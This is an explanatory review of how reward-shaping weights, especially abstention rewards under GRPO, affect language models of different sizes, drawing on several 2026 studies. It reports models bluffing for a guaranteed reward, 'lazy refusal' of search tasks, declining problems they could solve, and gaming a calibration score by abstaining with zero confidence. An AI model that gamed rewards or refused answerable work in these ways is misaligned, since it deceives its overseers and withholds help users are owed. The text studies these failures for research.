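# How Sensitivity to Reward Shaping Changes with Model Scale

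## Reward terms and what it means to be sensitive to them

In language model training, reward shaping means adding smaller bonuses and penalties to a main reward. The main reward might be for correct answers in mathematics, while the smaller terms depend on whether a response admits ignorance, refuses a request, runs too long, breaks a required format, or differs from what the model would have written before training. A developer sets the weight of each smaller term by hand.

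Those settings may not carry over from one model to another. A bonus for "I don't know" that makes one model suitably cautious could leave a second model guessing and make a third answer nothing. An obvious possible cause is model scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Whether settings carry over between model sizes matters in practice because experiments cost much less on a small model than on a large one. There is little direct evidence. Experiments cover models from 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, but few vary both a reward weight and model size, and larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too, especially in how often they are right.

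### From sampled responses to an update

A language model writes by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. In each round, the training program draws some responses from the model, which is called the policy in this setting. A scoring rule assigns each response a number, the reward. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The scoring rule may be a check against a known answer or a second network trained on human preferences. The policy learns only from its own responses, so a behaviour that never appears in the samples can't be rewarded.

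Designers who want several things at once usually add them up. For a prompt x and a response y, the total is

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

where R_task is the task reward, each r is an auxiliary reward term and each w is its reward weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe such a weighted sum as common practice. Their own length term is about as simple as these things get: 1 if the response stays within 4,000 tokens, 0 if it does not.

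An abstention term applies when the response is "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount, r_abs, for abstaining. On multiple-choice questions, they add a format term that checks whether the reasoning and the answer are inside the correct tags. A refusal term can similarly reward declining a dangerous request and penalize declining a harmless one (over-refusal).

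Reward terms are not always simply added together. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) uses a format reward of 0.1 that a response gets only when its answer earns nothing, so the format reward sets a minimum instead of adding to the answer reward. Liu and colleagues also try a length bonus that only correct responses can earn.

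One more term needs a definition of its own. The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The standard objective, as *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out, is to maximize the average of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the weight. The KL term is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of a ratio: the policy's probability for the response divided by the starting model's probability for it. Suppose the starting model abstains on 5% of questions and the policy now abstains on 50%. Counting only the choice between answering and abstaining, the KL term is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. With β = 0.04 that costs 0.03, which is very little beside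 a gap of 2 between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Shaping in the strict sense

Reward shaping had a narrower meaning before language models. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy, the one with the highest expected reward.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show how an added reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In their example, a bicycle earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 together, so repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards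 the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The cure is to pay for progress and charge the same amount for losing it. The designer picks a potential Φ, a number for every state that estimates how promising it is, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 the bicycle gains 3 going forward and loses 3 coming back, and a loop costs 2 as it did before the designer interfered.

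For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. When F is summed over a whole response, again with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. For episodes of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires the potential to be zero in every final state. The total is then −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cannot favour one response over another. The shaping terms can only change how early in the response the feedback arrives.

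*Length Value Model* (2026) describes a potential built from predictions of how much text is still to come. It gives the policy a signal at each token, but a short response receives no more total reward than a long one. An ordinary length penalty, by contrast, is designed to give the short response more reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term may change the best policy unless the designer knows something further about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this result to its own bonuses and stagnation penalties, which lack the required form and so are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Nearly all the terms people add when training language models also lack this guarantee, and this is deliberate. A bonus for answering "I don't know" would be pointless if the best policy stayed the same. Below, "reward shaping" includes terms that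 can change the best policy.

A potential-based term does not change which behavior earns the most reward, so in theory models of different sizes could differ only in how quickly they learn that behavior. An abstention bonus does change which behavior is best, by an amount that can vary from model to model.

### What group normalization does to a reward

Much of the evidence comes from one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict rewards. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each with the rest. Response i gets the advantage

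A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. "Group normalization" refers to the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group of four responses to one question contains one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 respectively, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The table also shows the same group after multiplying every reward by ten and, separately, after raising only the abstention reward to 0.5.

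| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward × 10 | Advantage | Reward, r_abs = 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.51 | 10 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.26 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −10 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −10 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.98 |

Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect after normalization, because the mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold and the factor cancels. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect either. An abstention reward of 0.5 therefore matters only relative to the rewards for right and wrong answers, between which it lies. Similarly, any other auxiliary term matters only in proportion to the rest of the reward.

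The KL penalty is a special case because algorithms apply it at different points in the calculation. In PPO, as Shao and colleagues describe it, the penalty is part of the reward at each token, so multiplying the task reward by ten would make the penalty ten times weaker by comparison. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, outside the normalization, so its coefficient β is weighed against advantages rather than raw rewards. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, and Jayadas and colleagues set it to 0.001. The widely used library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets it to zero by default, which removes the penalty.

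When a group contains only two different rewards, normalization removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fraction ρ of the group has the higher reward, the advantages are √((1−ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1−ρ)) for the lower. With one correct response and three wrong ones, they are 1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The size of the penalty therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. In the training runs that He and colleagues examined, such groups were rare and became rarer.

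The same reward weight can act differently on two models because their groups of samples contain different mixes of rewards. If a policy gets a question right every time, every sample in the group has the same reward and the policy receives no signal, whereas a weaker policy gets mixed results on the same question and does receive one. Scale could therefore matter even if the models don't differ in how they respond to a reward, and few experiments check for this.

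Without the division, advantages keep the size of the reward gap, but Hugging Face warns that the size of each update then depends on the raw reward scale. When Liu and colleagues left out the division while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a fixed format, none of its test outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Normalization can also enlarge a tiny reward term when everything else in a group is tied, which matters for length penalties.

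### The answering threshold

For abstention, unlike most other behaviours, a little algebra gives the best policy exactly. Let q be the chance that the model's answer to a question is right. Under the reward of +1 for right, −1 for wrong and r_abs for abstaining, answering earns on average

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1.

Answering is better than abstaining when 2q − 1 > r_abs, that is, when

q > (1 + r_abs)/2.

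The right-hand side is the answering threshold. With r_abs = 0.3 it is 0.65, so a model should answer only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. The threshold is 0.5 with r_abs = 0 and 0.375 with r_abs = −0.25. With r_abs = −0.5 it is 0.25, which is the chance that a blind guess among four options is right, so abstaining on such a question no longer has any advantage.

Other researchers fix the reward for abstaining at 0 and vary the error penalty λ, the amount lost for a wrong answer. Answering then earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is above zero when

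q > λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, invert the formula to set the penalty for a desired threshold t at t/(1 − t). (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and they point out that most popular tests of language models are scored this way. On these tests, a guess is never worse than "I don't know", and is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

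The two notations describe the same family of rewards. Subtracting r_abs from all three rewards in the first notation and dividing by 1 − r_abs gives +1, 0 and −λ, where λ = (1 + r_abs)/(1 − r_abs). An abstention reward of 0.3 is equivalent to an error penalty of about 1.86, and one of 0.5 to a penalty of 3. Because added constants and common factors do not affect GRPO's updates, it would train a model identically under either notation, as long as the reward has no other terms.

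However, equal changes in a weight can move the threshold by different amounts. Raising r_abs by 0.1 always moves the threshold by 0.05. Raising λ from 1 to 2 moves it from 0.5 to 0.67, while raising λ from 9 to 10 moves it by less than 0.01. A model that hardly reacts when λ goes from 9 to 10 may therefore still be sensitive.

The analysis so far describes the best policy, which training may not find. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give an example caused by group normalization. Suppose a policy abstains so often that each group contains at most one answer. That answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of λ. On average, GRPO then pushes the policy towards answering whenever q is above 0.5. With λ = 4.5, the designer wanted a threshold of 0.82, so GRPO pushes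 the policy to answer when it should abstain on every question with q between 0.5 and 0.82.

### Three differences inside one measurement

Reward sensitivity is how much a behaviour changes, after the same training, for a given change in a reward weight. If raising r_abs from 0 to 0.3 lifts one model's abstention rate from 20% to 50%, and another's from 20% to 30%, the first is three times as sensitive over that range. Sensitivity can differ between ranges of the same weight. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, lowering the weight on their length term from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed how often the model overran the limit on a set of competition problems by less than half a percentage point. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25. Testing only weights between 0.5 and 1 would have suggested that the model was insensitive to the length term.

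Jha and colleagues attribute "high reward sensitivity" to a 2-billion-parameter Granite model, whose abstention rate varied much more than that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Such a comparison can reflect at least three things.

The best behaviour under the reward may differ between the models. For abstention this is almost unavoidable, because the models share a threshold but differ in their chances of being right. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions, sorted for each model by its chance of answering correctly, and each model estimates its chances accurately and follows the rule perfectly.

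| Model | Questions with q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.3 | Abstentions at r_abs = 0.1 (threshold 0.55) | Abstentions at r_abs = 0.3 (threshold 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| More accurate | 60 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 40 |

The more accurate model abstains far less at both settings because more of its questions lie above the threshold, not because size has an effect of its own. An experimenter who saw only the last two columns might well conclude that bigger models resist abstention rewards. The hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, would also mislead, by making the more accurate model look worse. At r_abs = 0.3, the less accurate model answers 30 questions and gets about 3 wrong, while the more accurate one answers 60 and gets about 6 wrong. The more accurate model makes more errors only because it answers more questions, as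 it should under this reward.

Accuracy alone does not determine the change between the two settings. The change equals the number of questions whose q lies between the two thresholds, which is 30 for the less accurate model and 25 for the other. If 20 of the less accurate model's middling questions dropped to q = 0.3, its change would shrink to 10, and the model would be both less accurate and less sensitive. Predicting reward sensitivity therefore requires the full distribution of q across questions, not just an average test score. Real models also estimate q only roughly, and He and colleagues present the threshold rule as a description of ideal behaviour, not a guarantee about a trained model.

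Two models heading for the same behaviour may learn it at different speeds, so one could be further along when training stops. Speed depends heavily on how often the model already shows the behaviour before training. If it abstains 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has about an 8% chance of containing at least one abstention to reward; at 10%, the chance is 57%. Jayadas and colleagues argue from this that the shape of the reward should matter more as models shrink, because pretraining leaves small models with less probability on the useful behaviour, so their learning depends more on how informative the reward is. The argument is plausible, but their experiments used a single model of 0.8 billion parameters, so they could not test the part about size. It also does not obviously extend to abstention, since how readily a model says "I don't know" before training may depend more on its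 earlier fine-tuning than on its size.

Finally, the same change in behaviour can harm one model's other abilities more than another's. With Liu and colleagues' length term, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO cut its share of overlong responses on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 86% to 2%, but its accuracy there fell from 55% to 50%. If a larger model could shorten its responses just as much without losing accuracy, the two would look equally sensitive on a plot of response length, but a developer would want very different weights on the length term for them. Similarly, a model that has learned to abstain too often withholds answers it would have got right, which the hallucination rate alone does not reveal.

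## Abstention rewards at 2 and 4 billion parameters

In January 2026, Jha and colleagues concluded that larger models are more robust to abstention incentives. They had trained two models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. With an abstention reward of 0, Granite declined 78% of the test questions and Qwen declined 16%. Qwen's much higher accuracy before training alone accounts for most of that gap.

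### The experiment

The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each has four options, and Jha and colleagues added a fifth, "I Don't Know". They trained each model with GRPO for up to 500 steps, using LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. A model that chose the fifth option received a reward, r_abs, which they set to −0.5, −0.25, 0 or 0.3 in separate runs. They tested each trained model on about 100 questions.

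In one of their examples, whether the model should guess or decline to answer depends on r_abs. A version of Granite was asked which of four syndromes has no link with pheochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland. It ruled out two in its reasoning and then declined to answer. A blind guess between the other two would be right half the time. Declining is the better choice with r_abs at 0.3, guessing is better at −0.25, and at 0 it makes no difference.

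### What accuracy alone predicts

If a model cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best estimate of its chance of being right on any question is its overall accuracy. It therefore does best to answer every question if that accuracy is above the answering threshold, and none if it is below. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. The table compares this all-or-nothing prediction with each model's actual abstention rate.

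| r_abs | Answering threshold | Granite, predicted | Granite, observed | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 78% | 0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 41% |

The prediction fits Granite well, considering how crude it is. Abstention jumps between −0.25 and 0, where the threshold passes 46.8%. The calculation does not use model size, so a 70-billion-parameter model with the same accuracy would get the same prediction.

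Accuracy alone predicts a gap of 100 points between the two models at both of the higher rewards, which is wider than the gaps of 62 and 59 points that Jha and colleagues found. Size is therefore not needed to explain any part of the gap. This doesn't rule out an effect of size, because a prediction of 0% or 100% can only be wrong in one direction.

The results also fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. At a reward of 0.3, Granite answered no questions, so its accuracy was zero.

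### Qwen's 41%

A model that either answers every question or abstains on every question cannot abstain on 41% of them. Sampling error in Qwen's accuracy does not explain the gap either. Qwen's measured accuracy is 67.5%, only 2.5 percentage points above the threshold of 0.65, and the sampling error with about 100 questions is around five points. Its true accuracy could well be below the threshold, but then the predicted abstention rate would be 100%, which is no closer to 41%.

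Perhaps Qwen could partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with that ability should abstain on more questions as the threshold rises, as Qwen did, including some it would have answered correctly. At r_abs = 0.3, Qwen abstained on 41 of every 100 questions, but before training it had got only 32.5 of every 100 wrong. If training did not much change which questions it could answer, at least 8 or 9 of those 41 were questions it used to get right. Under this reward that is not a mistake, because at r_abs = 0.3 abstaining earns more on average than answering a question with a 60% chance of success. If Qwen did have more of this ability than Granite, the reason could be its size or a different training history.

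The 41% might also come from a model that was still changing. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. Saying that it follows received a reward of 1 with a valid proof and 0.6 without one. Saying that it does not follow could also receive more than 0.6, but only if a checker accepted the supporting work. When the conclusion does not follow, no valid proof exists, so saying that it follows is a bluff with a guaranteed reward of 0.6. This makes it a safe option, like "I don't know". When the average reward for trying the honest answer was 0.93 times the reward for bluffing, two runs that differed only in the order of the training data were equally honest through step 30. By step 100, one model gave the honest answer 76% of the time and the other 35%. In a run at 0.95, honesty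 rose from 6% at step 80 to 81% at step 120.

On the same scale, which counts a wrong answer as zero, Granite was at 0.94 with r_abs = 0 and Qwen was at 1.04 with r_abs = 0.3. These two settings matter most for the conclusion about size, and both are close to break-even. Jha and colleagues appear to have done one run at each setting. Sampling error does not include variation between runs, so a second run might have produced quite different figures for either model.

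The algorithm may also have moved the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculated that restoring it would shift the break-even ratio for one of their models from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not test this by training a model.

### Other models under similar rewards

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same models and questions, but several later experiments are relevant. The closest test of the all-or-nothing prediction is also by Bottman and Oblomkov, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. They chose four error penalties, two on each side of the point where this accuracy equals the threshold. The table gives the equivalent values of r_abs.

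| Equivalent r_abs | Answering threshold | Predicted abstention | Observed abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | 0.37 | 0% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0% | 3% |
| 0.49 | 0.75 | 100% | about 6% |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 100% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At lower penalties, it kept answering most problems below the threshold. So it behaved much as if it could not tell the two kinds of problem apart.

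The prediction fails in the third row because training raised the model's accuracy. At that penalty, accuracy on the problems the model answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, well short of the 90% needed for answering to earn more. Whether answering earns more than abstaining therefore depends on the model's accuracy during training, and a score from before training is only an initial estimate of that accuracy.

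The second row has the same threshold as Jha and colleagues' highest reward. At that threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on 3% of problems, the 4-billion-parameter model on 41% and the 2-billion-parameter model on 100%. Abstention rose as accuracy fell (70.1%, 67.5% and 46.8%, respectively) and did not follow model size. The tasks and training methods differed, so this is only suggestive, but it fits poorly with the idea that a larger model resists abstention rewards because it is larger.

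Results from larger models make it less clear what "robust" should mean. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. It used the same rewards for right and wrong answers as the Granite and Qwen experiments, with r_abs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three values of r_abs. In the ninth it varied by seven, and the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Changing the reward hardly affected how often these models abstained, so in that sense they were very robust. Yet at r_abs = −0.5 they abstained on between 8% and 81% of questions, while Granite and Qwen abstained on none.

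At r_abs = 0.5, the models in six of the nine cases would have received a higher reward by declining every question, so this stability did not reflect good judgement. Answering is worthwhile at that setting only when the chance of being correct is above 0.75, and more than a quarter of these models' answers were wrong.

The same team also tried abstention rewards from −1 to 0 on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At −1, where abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage fell abruptly, and further increases in the reward made little difference.

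Group normalization could produce this pattern, because the size of the gap between rewards does not matter in a group with only two different rewards. Only their order matters. Abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer as soon as r_abs rises above −1, and a right answer earns a higher reward than abstaining. On open-ended factual questions, a model tends to be consistently right or consistently wrong, so groups with only two different rewards should be common. On multiple-choice questions, an unsure model picks different options in different samples, so more groups contain all three outcomes, which may be why Granite did respond to the size of the reward.

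A model's earlier training can also affect whether abstention rises gradually or abruptly as the reward for it increases. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and abstaining earned a fixed amount between them. When they started reinforcement learning directly, the model abstained on 1.7% of questions with an abstention reward of 0 and on 99.9% with a reward of 0.05. When they first fine-tuned it on 5,000 worked examples of searching, abstention rose gradually, from 1.2% at a reward of 0 to 24% at 0.2, 42% at 0.6 and 44% at 0.8.

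The contrast resembles the one between Granite and Qwen, but here the models are the same size. Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest that searching is harder than declining, which biases models towards what they call "lazy refusal". Final accuracy cannot explain the contrast, because the two versions reached 49% and 55% with no reward for abstaining, both far above a threshold of 0.05. The gap was probably wider early in training, since a model that has not yet learned to search gets few answers right, which makes declining relatively more rewarding.

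Qwen 3 (4B) was not robust under every reward either. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested it on mathematics problems, with rewards based on how well its stated confidence matched its results. The model abstained on about 3% of problems before training. After training, it abstained on about 99% under a logarithmic score and under the Brier score (based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome), but on less than 1% under a variant of the logarithmic score. Used alone, rewards of this kind give a perfect score to a model that abstains and states zero confidence, because abstaining is judged wrong and the stated confidence matches that result.

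### Abstention that is never sampled

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on Hendrycks MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never learned to abstain, because it rarely wrote "I don't know" in its samples and so there were few abstentions to reward. This problem did not arise on MedMCQA, where "I Don't Know" was one of the listed options and even a model choosing at random would pick it a fifth of the time.

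The same model thus went from 0% to 100% abstention on one task, while its abstention rate on the other did not change, so model size alone does not determine reward sensitivity. A model may also look robust to an abstention reward because it never abstains during training, in which case raising the reward will not make it abstain.

Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning, and it then declined some of the mathematics problems. One version of the fine-tuning followed R-Tuning, in which the model first tries the training questions and then learns to express doubt about those it got wrong. In one problem, Granite had to count the points with whole-number coordinates at distance 3 from the origin. It found 27, when the answer is 30, and then declined to answer because it was unsure. Jha and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and say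 that it needs care.

Two later papers report similar results. The system in *Mem-π* (2026) generates stored experience for an agent to use, but can abstain by producing a special token. When that token's initial probability was near zero, the abstention rate rose slowly to about 21%. It never reached the level of a version that started near 50%, which settled within about 100 steps. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to handle problems that lack a necessary premise. Without supervised training first, reinforcement learning was slower and ended at a lower score. Supervised training alone scored 22.8 on the main test, compared with 51.7 after reinforcement learning.

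### A comparison that would isolate size

Granite and Qwen come from different companies, which used different training data and fine-tuning methods. With only one model from each family, any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of size. A better experiment would use several sizes from one family and choose questions for each model so that all the models have the same accuracy. Ideally, their chances of success would also be distributed the same way across questions. The models would need to abstain equally often at the start, since otherwise some would have more abstentions to learn from. Each setting would need several runs, continued until abstention stopped changing. Testing on 1,000 questions would cut the sampling error to about 1.6 points.

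A test requiring fewer resources would keep the two models but swap their accuracies, by training Granite on easier questions, of which it gets 67.5% right, and Qwen on harder ones, of which it gets 46.8% right. If the difference in accuracy caused the original gap, Qwen should be the model that stops answering.

Bottman and Oblomkov came close to this with their rule-checking task, where they changed a model's success rate and kept its size at 3 billion parameters. They first trained the model with a reward given only for answers with valid support, which raised the share of honest attempts that succeeded from 66% to 77%. Then they trained both the original and improved models with the same rewards. At the end of all three runs, the original model gave the honest answer less than half the time, while the improved one gave it 78% to 82% of the time. The higher success rate may not explain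 the whole difference, because the extra training had also settled how the model handled problems where the conclusion does follow, which probably helped.

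## One abstention reward from 3 to 70 billion parameters

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, came closest to testing several sizes from one family under the same reward. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion. Every model received +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention rose in all six models, but much less in the largest ones, partly because they made fewer errors to begin with. It is harder to tell whether they also respond less to the reward.

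### How GRPO credits an abstention

With r_abs at 0, the answering threshold is 0.5. This threshold takes effect even if the model does not state its confidence, because GRPO compares responses within a group, and the mix of right and wrong answers in the group roughly measures how well the model knows the question.

If a group of eight contains two abstentions and six wrong answers, the abstentions have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. Wei and colleagues call these groups "pro-abstention", and they call groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention". When they trained Llama3.1-8B, the share of abstentions rose in the pro-abstention groups and fell in the anti-abstention groups.

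The label "anti-abstention" is too broad, though. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is below zero, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5 and abstaining has an advantage of 0.71. With five right answers, two abstentions and one wrong answer, the advantage of abstaining is −0.71. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule from these counts, that abstaining is the better choice when fewer than half of the group's attempted answers are right.

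A binary reward gives abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers. A group without a correct answer therefore provides no signal, and a group with one discourages abstaining, so the abstention rate can only fall. In Wei and colleagues' run with this reward, it soon fell to almost zero.

Pan and colleagues also tried an abstention reward that rises as the group's success rate falls, from −1 when every attempt is right to +1 when every attempt is wrong. Compared with a fixed reward of 0, it improved their main abstention score by 0.15 points and lowered accuracy by 0.76. They ran each version once, so these differences may be noise. A small effect would make sense, since comparing attempts within a group already adjusts the credit for abstaining to the question's difficulty.

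### Six models before and after training

The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and the models could read up to 50 retrieved web pages for each one. For every size, Wei and colleagues report the hallucination rate on CRAG, H, and a truthfulness score, T, which is accuracy minus H. They don't report abstention by size, but it must equal 100 − T − 2H because every response is correct, wrong or an abstention. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama this gives 24.0%, the same figure they report for that model in another experiment. The columns marked "derived" come from this formula or from the hallucination rates.

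| Model | H before | H after | Errors removed (derived) | Abstention before (derived) | Abstention after (derived) | Rise in points (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.4% | 16.2% | 64% | 9.5% | 45.7% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 17.3% | 55% | 12.6% | 32.3% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.1% | 18.2% | 33% | 16.7% | 23.6% | 7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 45.1% | 21.5% | 52% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 22 |
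| Llama3.1-8B | 43.5% | 19.4% | 55% | 7.7% | 24.0% | 16 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 26.4% | 17.3% | 34% | 15.1% | 24.8% | 10 |

In both families, abstention rose less in larger models. The rise also differed between families, by 14 points for the two 3-billion-parameter models, which is slightly more than the difference between the smallest and largest Llama models. Accuracy fell from 45% to 38% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and by less than a point in the largest Llama. It rose in the other four models, by 8 points in Llama3.1-8B and by 1 to 2 points in the rest.

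### Fewer errors to convert, or a weaker response

The larger models may be less sensitive to the reward, or they may just have had fewer errors to turn into abstentions. Wei and colleagues attribute the small models' larger gains to their higher error rates. If that fully explained the difference, every model would remove about the same proportion of its errors.

This roughly holds from 3 to 8 billion parameters, where hallucination rates fell by between 52% and 64%, but the two largest models' rates fell by only about a third. If the 32-billion-parameter Qwen had matched the smallest Qwen's 64% cut, its rate would have fallen by 17 percentage points instead of 9. By this estimate, a lower starting rate explains a little over half of the gap in percentage-point reductions between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and about two thirds of the gap for Llama.

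The remainder could still come from where the models started. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, the two smaller Llama models each abstained on 15% before training, and the largest on 36%. After training, the shares were 58%, 55% and 59%, in order of size. All three Llama models therefore ended at about the same rate, and the largest had started closer to it. The Qwen models did not converge. Their shares went from 17%, 25% and 38% to 74%, 65% and 56%.

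It is also unclear whether the larger models should have removed more errors. The reward favors answering when the chance of being right is 70%, and such answers will be wrong 30% of the time. After training, the share of wrong answers among those given ranged from 23% to 31% across the models and was lowest in the largest ones. Distinguishing leftover guesses from reasonable attempts would require each model's chance of success on each question, which the published totals do not include.

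Wei and colleagues also tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models on three question sets they had not used in training, and the results favour the idea of a weaker response.

| Question set | Llama3.1-8B, H before and after | Llama3.3-70B, H before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 50.7% → 24.9% | 30.8% → 26.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% → 14.9% | 19.6% → 17.4% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% → 15.9% | 37.7% → 23.3% |

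The smaller model started with far more errors than the larger one on all three and finished with fewer, although it also gave fewer correct answers. On HotpotQA, the larger model's abstention rate fell slightly, from 18% to 17% by the same formula. The larger model had fewer errors to turn into abstentions, but that can't explain why it finished with more errors than the smaller one. Perhaps training changed the larger model less, so that less of its new tendency to abstain carried over to unfamiliar questions. However, the two models come from different Llama releases, and the difference may be due to their earlier training.

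Measuring reward sensitivity requires training the same model under different rewards, so comparing models before and after training is not enough. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B under both a binary reward and one that gave 0 for abstaining. On CRAG with retrieval, the models abstained on 1% or less of questions under the binary reward, compared with 32% and 24% when abstaining earned 0. No such pair of runs exists for the 3-, 32- or 70-billion-parameter models.

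Abstention can vary a lot without any change in model size. When the same two models had to answer CRAG questions without web pages, the trained Qwen abstained on 66% and the trained Llama on 45%. Removing the pages raised Qwen's abstention rate by 34 points, more than the 22-point difference between the trained 3- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

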